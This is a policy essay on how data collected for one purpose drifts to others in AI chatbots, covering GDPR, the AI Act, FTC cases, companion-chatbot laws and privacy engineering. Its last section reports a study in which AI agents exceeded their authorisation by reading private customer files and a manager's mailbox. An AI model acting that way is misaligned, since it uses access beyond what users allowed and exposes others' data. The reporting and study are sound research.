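The Fitbit commitments bind one company. The GDPR applies a more general rule, purpose limitation, to anyone who handles personal data in the EU. A company must collect data for "specified, explicit and legitimate" purposes and may not then use it in a way that is incompatible with them. If it wants to use the data for something new without asking for consent, it has to consider five factors:

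- how closely the new purpose is linked to the original one
- the context in which it collected the data, especially its relationship with the person
- how sensitive the data is
- what the new use could mean for the person
- what safeguards it has, such as encryption or replacing names with codes

Suppose a chatbot company collected a user's description of chest pain to answer a medical question and now wants to use it to choose an antacid ad. The link between the purposes is weak. The user came for advice and revealed something about their health, and the ad might delay a visit to the doctor. Encryption would protect the message from thieves but wouldn't change what the company does with it. The company would very probably fail the test. It would do much better if it removed the user's name and used the message to find out why the chatbot gives poor advice about chest pain.

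The GDPR's compatibility test resembles contextual integrity, since both depend on the relationship in which someone shared the information. But the GDPR compares a new use with the purpose the company stated. If a company lists advertising among its purposes from the start, advertising isn't a new purpose and the test doesn't apply. The company still needs a legal basis such as consent, which is why OpenAI asks Europeans before personalising their ads. The test gives more protection to conversations from before ChatGPT carried ads, because advertising could hardly have been part of the reason for collecting them.

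European regulators tried to stop companies from stating purposes that cover everything. In 2013 their joint advisory body, the Article 29 Working Party, warned that phrases such as "improving users' experience" or "marketing purposes" are usually too vague. A chatbot's maker may find it hard to be more specific because it doesn't know what people will type, but it can say what it will do with their words. "To answer you", "to train future models" and "to choose ads" are three clear purposes, and a person could accept the first without the others.

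In *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems*, Biega and Finck (2021) argue that purpose limitation is not obsolete, though they accept that reusing data can be beneficial. Critics object that the principle prevents valuable discoveries. Recordings from voice-operated devices, for example, could help train software to detect illness. Biega and Finck quote legal scholars who thought the principle would have to be abandoned because large datasets are useful precisely when companies can reuse them. They respond with research showing that personalised search and recommendations improve less and less as companies add more data, and that some systems work well even after researchers shuffle data between users' profiles.

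They are more worried about how the rule works in practice. Engineers have few concrete guidelines for applying it, regulators don't enforce it enough, and removing a person's data from a trained model can be very expensive. WhatsApp's unresolved Irish fine shows how slowly enforcement can move even when a regulator acts.

### The AI Act's "intended purpose"

The GDPR protects people's data, so it places few limits on a company that changes an assistant's target without using anyone's data in a new way. The EU's AI Act might seem better suited, because many of its rules depend on a system's "intended purpose". The Act defines this as the use the provider intends for the system, as described in its instructions, advertising and technical documents.

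Whether the Act treats a system as high-risk depends partly on its intended purpose. The list of high-risk uses includes choosing job applicants, deciding who gets credit and assessing claims for public benefits. An employer that turns a general chatbot into a system for ranking applicants takes on the legal duties of a provider, including managing risks, keeping records and making sure that people can oversee the system. The Act works well for this kind of drift because a company can't avoid these duties by pointing out that someone else built the chatbot for another purpose.

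But commercial pressure usually moves chatbots towards uses that are not on the high-risk list, such as keeping people company or recommending mattresses. A company that shifts its assistant towards these uses does not take on those duties. The definition of intended purpose also relies on the provider's description. If a company says that its assistant helps with anything, it can tune the assistant for return visits, or watch users start using it as a therapist, without changing the intended purpose.

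The Act bans manipulative techniques that seriously distort people's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. These bans took effect in February 2025 and apply regardless of the provider's stated purpose. They could cover a chatbot that learns to encourage a few vulnerable users in dangerous plans, but probably not one that keeps millions of people chatting for another minute.

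The EU AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring. It also proposed GDPR amendments that would make it easier for companies to train AI on personal data without consent. Legislators can weaken a legal boundary too, but they have to do it in public, and opponents have time to argue against it.

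### American enforcement and deleted models

The United States has no general rule of purpose limitation. The FTC relies mainly on a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, which lets it act when a company breaks a promise or changes one unfairly.

An early case concerned Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading course. Its privacy policy promised not to rent out customers' information, but the company rented it out anyway and then rewrote the policy to allow this. In 2004 the FTC argued that applying the new policy to information collected under the old one was unfair unless customers agreed. Gateway settled and gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals. In February 2024 the FTC warned AI companies that they could break the law in the same way by quietly changing their terms to allow training on users' data.

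This protects people who relied on an earlier promise, but it leaves a company free to offer worse terms to newcomers. Google made the same distinction in its DoubleClick change when it asked existing users to agree to the combination but turned it on for new ones. The approach also gives companies a reason to stay vague, because they can't break a specific promise they never made.

When the FTC does find deception, a fine may be smaller than the profit. It used a more fitting remedy against Everalbum, a Californian company whose Ever app stored people's photos. In 2017 the app began to use face recognition to group pictures of the same person. Everalbum suggested that it would do this only for users who turned the feature on, but it was on by default for most users, who at first couldn't turn it off. The company also combined millions of faces from users' photos with public collections to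 develop face recognition, which it sold to businesses. It told users that it would delete their photos if they closed their accounts, but it kept the photos.

Everalbum's settlement with the FTC became final in May 2021. It required the company to delete the photos of people who had closed their accounts, the face data it had created without consent, and any models or algorithms it had developed with users' photos, but it imposed no fine. Deleting only the photos would have let the company keep what it had gained from them, which was also the complaint about Loris.

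The FTC has since required other companies to delete models, including the former Weight Watchers in 2022 and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in 2023. The remedy would be much harder to use against a leading chatbot. A face-recognition model trained on one app's photos is fairly easy to identify and replace, but a large language model may have learned from a billion sources, only some of them improper. Deleting it would also take a useful product away from people who did nothing wrong, and a regulator might hesitate for that reason, as the Indian tribunal did over WhatsApp. The threat is therefore probably most credible against small companies and specialised models.

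### Rules for companion chatbots

American states have begun to regulate some of the ways chatbots keep people talking. A New York law that took effect in November 2025 requires companies that run AI companions to direct users who show signs of suicidal thoughts to crisis services. The companies must also remind users at least every three hours of continuous use that they are not talking to a human.

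California's Senate Bill 243, which took effect in January 2026, has similar rules about suicide. For users the company knows are minors, it also requires a reminder every three hours to take a break and measures to prevent sexually explicit content. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000.

California's definition is particularly useful for dealing with purpose drift because it is based on what a chatbot can do, which avoids the main weakness of "intended purpose". With exceptions such as customer-service bots, the law covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. A general assistant can therefore fall under it even if its maker calls it a tool for answering questions.

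The rules hardly affect the incentive to bring people back. An early version of the California bill would have restricted unpredictable rewards and other methods of increasing engagement, but legislators removed that provision before passing the bill. A reminder after three hours is also a weak limit when most people's conversations last minutes.

Washington State's House Bill 2225 (2026) addresses these tactics more directly by prohibiting "manipulative engagement techniques" aimed at minors, such as simulating loneliness or guilt when a user wants to leave. A company could still stop using guilt but keep using cliffhangers, which worked better in the experiments on companion apps. A law that names particular tactics may also encourage companies to find new ones. But it gives a regulator something visible to check, which a ban on maximising engagement would not.

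### How the boundaries compare

| Boundary | Who can remove it | Pressure on it | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's behaviour review | The company | Good A/B test results | Failed in 2025 | The reviewers couldn't block a launch |
| DoubleClick data kept apart from names | The company | A rival tracked people by name | Held for nine years, failed in 2016 | Google rewrote its own policy |
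| WhatsApp data kept apart from Facebook | The company | The value of account details for ads | Failed in 2016 | No regulator had made it a condition |
| Claude kept free of ads | The company | Little so far | Untested | Anthropic earns its money elsewhere |
| Fitbit health data kept out of Google's ads | The company, with the Commission's consent | Health data is valuable to advertisers | Held so far, on public evidence | Precise terms, regular audits and a severe penalty |
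| FTC's 2011 order against Twitter | The FTC | Twitter lived mainly on ads | Failed | The order was general, and enforcement came years later |
| GDPR consent for personalised ads in ChatGPT | EU legislators | OpenAI needs ad income | Held so far | Courts had narrowed the alternatives to consent |
| AI Act's rules on changed purposes | EU legislators | Competition for users | Untested | Ads and companionship are not high-risk uses |
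| US ban on deception, in Everalbum's case | Congress | Sales of face recognition | Failed, then partly repaired | The FTC acted late but made the company delete its models |
| New York and California companion laws | State legislators | Return visits and subscriptions | Untested | They are new and leave most retention tactics alone |

We can't estimate from the table what share of boundaries fail, because failures lead to complaints, court cases or angry articles, while a company that turns down a profitable use of its data rarely tells anyone. If Google had kept DoubleClick's records separate to this day, hardly anyone would write about the promise. Some failures also stay hidden, as Twitter's did for years, so the successes in the table are less certain than the failures.

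## Engineering that makes reuse difficult

Promises, reviews and laws all leave a company holding data that it could use for something else, but engineering can change that. If a description of chest pain never leaves the user's phone, the company can't use it to choose an ad for antacids. If the company deletes the message as soon as the chatbot has answered, it can't use the message two months later. Other designs still allow the second use, but make it harder by requiring engineers to rebuild the system, or make the change visible to outsiders.

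Such a barrier protects users while it lasts, even from a company that wants to break its word. But the company that built the barrier can usually remove it.

### Processing on the device and deleting data

On-device processing runs software on the user's own phone or speaker instead of the company's servers. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* gives two main reasons to prefer this. Data spread over millions of devices has no central point of attack, and researchers can inspect the hardware and software. A device can also do only part of the work. Biega and Finck describe a design for personalised search in which the device sends the search company only broad topics that interest the user. The company might learn that somebody likes cooking, but not which recipes they looked up.

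Phones can't run the largest language models, so many requests still go to a server. The company can limit later uses of that data by deleting it quickly. This may hurt performance less than the company fears, since Biega and Finck cite simulations in which recommendation systems worked well with only recent data. They also note that in 2020 Google began deleting new users' web activity by default after 3 or 18 months. That prevents some much later uses, but data kept for 18 months can still be used to choose ads.

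### Two designs for contact tracing

Contact-tracing apps, which warned people who had been near someone with Covid-19, tested both methods. Two designs did much the same job but left very different records behind, so the comparison is useful even though the pressure to reuse the data came from states rather than markets.

*BlueTrace* describes the protocol used by Singapore's app, TraceTogether. Phones that came close to each other exchanged temporary codes over Bluetooth. Each code contained an encrypted user ID, and only the health authority had the key. When people tested positive, they uploaded the codes their phones had collected, and the authority decrypted them to find out whom to call.

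The government had taken privacy seriously. Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge, told Parliament in *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data* (2021) that the app did not record location, encrypted its data on the phone or a separate token, and deleted it after 25 days. In June 2020, he had said the data would be used "purely" for contact tracing, according to the newsletter We, The Citizens.

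On 4 January 2021 another minister, Desmond Tan, confirmed that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations (Tan (2021), in *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*). They had already done so in a murder case. Balakrishnan admitted the next day that he had not thought of the criminal procedure law when he gave his assurance.

The encryption and deletion had worked as intended, but the police could order people to hand over their phones, and a public authority held the key that turned the codes into names. Singapore therefore needed a law to restrict police use, which many people had thought the design already did. MDDI's *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021) sets out the government's bill, which limited police use to seven categories of serious offence, including terrorism and kidnapping.

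Apple and Google built a different system into their phones. Phones again exchanged codes, but a person who tested positive uploaded the keys that had generated their own codes, not the codes they had collected from others. *Bluetooth-based COVID-19 Proximity Tracing Proposals* (2020) treats this as the central difference between the two kinds of design. All other phones then downloaded the keys and checked them against the codes they had received. Google emphasises that all matching happened on the device. The companies considered designs with a central server but rejected them, according to the privacy association IAPP. Their choice avoided creating a map of who had met whom.

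So there was no central list of contacts for the police to demand. A seized phone would have contained random codes that no authority could turn into names, although police with two phones might still have been able to show that their owners had met.

The drawback of this protection was that health officials could not see whom the system had warned. Singapore, by contrast, credited TraceTogether and its other digital tools with cutting the average contact-tracing time from four days to less than one and a half.

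The Apple and Google design prevented a central list of contacts, but it did not prevent new uses of the Bluetooth function. *A Critique of the Google Apple Exposure Notification (GAEN) Framework* (2020) warns that once the function is on people's phones, somebody will eventually propose another use for it and call it proportionate. The only protection against this was the companies' promise, in Google's *Exposure Notification FAQ v1.1*, to limit access to public health authorities and to switch the system off, region by region, when it was no longer needed.

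### Alexa's recordings

Amazon stored children's voice recordings from its assistant, Alexa, that were also useful for teaching the software to understand children, who speak differently from adults. In 2023 the FTC accused Amazon of keeping these recordings indefinitely unless a parent asked it to delete them, and of failing to delete all the transcripts even when parents did ask. Amazon settled for $25 million and agreed not to create or improve products using recordings that people had asked it to delete.

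Improving Alexa's speech recognition is much closer to the original purpose of the recordings than selling toys would be, and Amazon listed it among its reasons for keeping them. The case is therefore weak evidence of a changed purpose, but good evidence of how training weakens deletion, because a company that can use old recordings to improve a product has a reason to keep all of them. FTC Commissioner Bedoya replied in *Statement of Commissioner Alvaro M. Bedoya* (2023) that wanting to improve algorithms does not override legal limits on keeping data.

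Some owners of Amazon's Echo speakers could choose "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", which made the device process their speech itself. Amazon ended this option on 28 March 2025. SecurityWeek's *Amazon Ends Little-Used Privacy Feature That Let Echo Users Opt Out* reports that Amazon justified this by saying that its new generative AI features needed the cloud and that less than 0.03% of customers used the option. But the option had worked on only three Echo models, and only in English in the United States.

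Amazon's reason explains why the new features need the cloud, but not why people who didn't want those features had to lose the option. Amazon moved these users to a setting called "Don't save recordings", which sends their recordings to the company. They now rely on Amazon's promise not to keep the recordings instead of a technical barrier. Less than two years before the change, the FTC had accused Amazon of breaking its promises about deletion.

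### End-to-end encryption

With end-to-end encryption, the sender's device scrambles a message so that only the recipient's device can unscramble it. The company that carries the message can't read it, so it can't use the contents to choose ads or train a model.

Meta gave Instagram users this option for direct messages in 2023 and removed it on 8 May 2026. Help Net Security's *Instagram messaging encryption removed, and privacy advocates are pushing back* notes that Instagram can now access the messages' content, but this doesn't establish that Meta uses them for advertising. Meta said very few people had turned encryption on. *Built to fail* (Sifaoui, 2026) points out that it was off by default and available only in some regions, so low use was to be expected.

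Amazon and Meta both cited low use to justify removing options they had made hard to use. A barrier that is on for everyone is harder to remove quietly. Ending WhatsApp's end-to-end encryption, for example, would affect every user at once.

An ordinary cloud chatbot can't use end-to-end encryption, because the model has to read a question to answer it. Apple gives this as its reason for building a different system.

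### Sealed hardware that outsiders can inspect

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests that are too demanding for its phones and computers. The design lets a server read a request while keeping Apple's own staff out. It works roughly as follows:

1. The phone asks for available servers through a relay run by another company. The relay hides the phone's internet address, so Apple can't steer a particular person's request to a particular server.
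2. Each server supplies an attestation, a cryptographic proof of exactly which software it is running.
3. The phone checks this proof against a public log of the versions Apple has approved. Apple can't delete an entry from the log without detection. If there is no match, the phone sends nothing.
4. If there is a match, the phone encrypts the request so that only the servers it has checked can open it.
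5. The server answers and deletes the request. It has no remote access for staff and no general-purpose logging, and on restarting it discards the keys to anything left on its disk.

Apple also promised to publish the software itself within 90 days of logging it. Apple could still write a version that saved every question for advertising, but its phones would reject that version unless Apple put it in the log, where researchers could find it. This makes it difficult for Apple to change the system's purpose secretly, though it could still do so openly if it accepted the embarrassment. Researchers might need months to notice a change, however, and Apple controls the phone software that checks the log.

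In 2026 Apple extended the system to Google's data centres. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, its devices will still trust only software that Apple has approved. If the design works, Google, which earns most of its money from advertising, can't read the questions people send to these computers.

Meta built a similar system, which WhatsApp uses for tasks such as summarising unread messages. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) explains that AMD and Nvidia supply the chips and another company, Cloudflare, keeps the log. The servers don't store earlier turns of a conversation, so the phone resends the history with every request. Meta argues that guaranteeing which code is running lets it enforce purpose limitation, since code that only summarises messages can't also use them to choose ads.

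PPC Land reports that in May 2026, five days after Instagram lost its encryption, Meta announced Incognito Chat, which uses the same system for conversations with its AI assistant. Meta gives up valuable advertising data in these chats, because it uses ordinary conversations with its AI to choose ads. But users have to turn on the private mode, so Meta probably still gets most of that data.

### What the auditors found

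Sealed hardware is hard to build correctly. The security firm Trail of Bits examined Meta's system before launch and found 28 problems, eight of them severe, according to its report *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026).

In one case, the server loaded some settings after taking the fingerprint of its software. A dishonest employee could have used those settings to add code that copied every message, and the fingerprint would still have looked correct. In another, the attestation had no protection against reuse. An attacker who broke into one server could have saved its attestation and keys, then set up a fake server anywhere that WhatsApp would trust.

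Meta fixed 16 of the problems fully and four partly before launch, and chose to leave eight minor ones. It is encouraging that outsiders found serious faults in time, but the audit also shows that a system can pass its own checks while leaking everything. Another firm spent 115 person-days on a separate review, according to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), and few researchers can do that much work each time the software changes.

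Meta's system is also less open than Apple's. Meta gives the software to "eligible" researchers instead of publishing it for everyone, and Trail of Bits found that outsiders still had difficulty reproducing it exactly.

### What sealed processing leaves open

An operator can change the purpose of a sealed system even though it cannot read any of the messages. Meta logs fingerprints of its models and system prompts but keeps the contents private. If Meta added an instruction to end each answer with an enticing question, researchers would see that the prompt had changed, but not how. Meta also collects counters from the servers, such as the number of requests, so it could see that use had risen without reading any messages.

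The same secrecy would hide an instruction to favour a sponsor. Nothing suggests that Meta has given either instruction, but the published safeguards protect what users write and don't protect the model's aims. An inspector would need to read the prompts to rule out either one.

Some of the text leaves the sealed system, too. If a question needs current information, the model writes a web search and sends it unencrypted to Meta, which passes it to a search company. Meta limits each search to 100 characters and each question to five searches, doesn't attach the user's identity, and lets people see the searches or turn them off. These are good precautions, but a search within the limit can still reveal private health details, such as "burning chest pain after meals for three weeks."

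Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) observes that Apple's promise to keep no user data can hold if the system only answers users' questions, but not if Apple also trains on them. A trained model retains traces of its data that are hard to remove. A regulator can order a company to delete the whole model, but a company that wants complete deletion has to delete the data before training on it.

### Labels that tie data to a purpose

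Most companies will keep some data, which they can label by purpose. When a user gives a phone number for security, the system stores it with the label "login only". Every program that requests data has to declare a purpose, which the database compares with the label. The database then gives the number to a login program but returns an error message to an advertising program.

Labels of this kind could have stopped Twitter's advertising tool from accidentally matching phone numbers that users had provided for security. They put into code a transmission principle, the term in contextual integrity theory for a condition on how information may flow. Google applies a similar restriction to a whole database by storing Fitbit data separately.

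A label works only if it follows the data. If a company copies a chat into a spreadsheet, or uses it to predict that someone will soon want antacids, the copy and the prediction need the same label as the chat. Engineers can automate much of this labelling, but one unlabelled copy is enough to make it fail. Models are even harder to label, because one model may learn from millions of records with different labels.

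The company also writes the labels, so it can define "improving the service" broadly enough to include advertising, or change "to answer the user" to "to answer the user and personalise ads" with one edit. Labels are therefore best at preventing accidental reuse. They can reveal a deliberate change only if outsiders can see the edit history, much as researchers can see Apple's log.

Strict limits on data can also harm users. Biega and Finck warn that collecting less data may make a system worse for some groups than for others, and that a company without sensitive details such as ethnicity will find it harder to check for discrimination. As a compromise, the company could keep those details but label them for use in fairness checks only.

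### Agents that exceed their permission

AI agents create a new difficulty for labels and permissions because agents choose what to look at. An agent given access to a mailbox for one task may read far more than the task needs.

*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 648 office, shopping, security and other tasks. Each task had a permitted route and a tempting shortcut that went beyond what the user had authorised. In one example, a user asks for a follow-up email to a customer. The agent already has the contact record it needs, but without any attacker or hidden instruction telling it to, it also searches private customer files and a manager's mailbox to improve the draft.

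| Model | Completed the task | Exceeded its permission | Completed the task within its permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 57.1% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 92.5% | 60.5% | 37.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 91.9% | 43.4% | 52.7% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 82.5% | 23.6% | 62.7% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 26.9% | 2.9% | 25.1% |

The most capable models overstepped their permissions most often, usually by collecting too much data early in the task. Llama-4-Maverick seldom did, mainly because it completed few tasks. Ministral, a middling model, completed the most tasks without overstepping.

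These rates don't show how often agents overstep in ordinary use. The researchers designed the shortcuts to be tempting, and kept a task only if at least two of eight trial runs took a shortcut. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B produced half of those trial runs, which may be partly why it later had the highest rate. In a human check of 20 tasks, the permitted route was sound in only 70%. Still, for 86% of the tasks the researchers analysed, at least one model completed the task without overstepping, so the shortcuts were mostly unnecessary.

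Making the agent plan before acting was not a good remedy. It cut Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's rate of overstepping from 61% to 8%, but it also cut the task completion rate from 94% to 23% among runs in which the model behaved properly.

Cao and colleagues relate their work to two projects from 2025. EU-Agent-Bench tests whether agents break European law when users make harmless requests, and Progent controls an agent's privileges while the agent runs. Progent is closer to a technical boundary. If the agent writing the email can open only one contact record, it cannot read the manager's mailbox, even if the mailbox looks useful.

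The agents in these tests overstepped because more information seemed helpful, not because they had advertisers to please. Commercial pressure could make that worse in two ways. First, anything an agent reads may end up in records that its maker can reuse. Second, narrow permissions mean that users have to approve more requests, which is a nuisance, so a company that wants people to use its agent often has a reason to ask for broad access just once.
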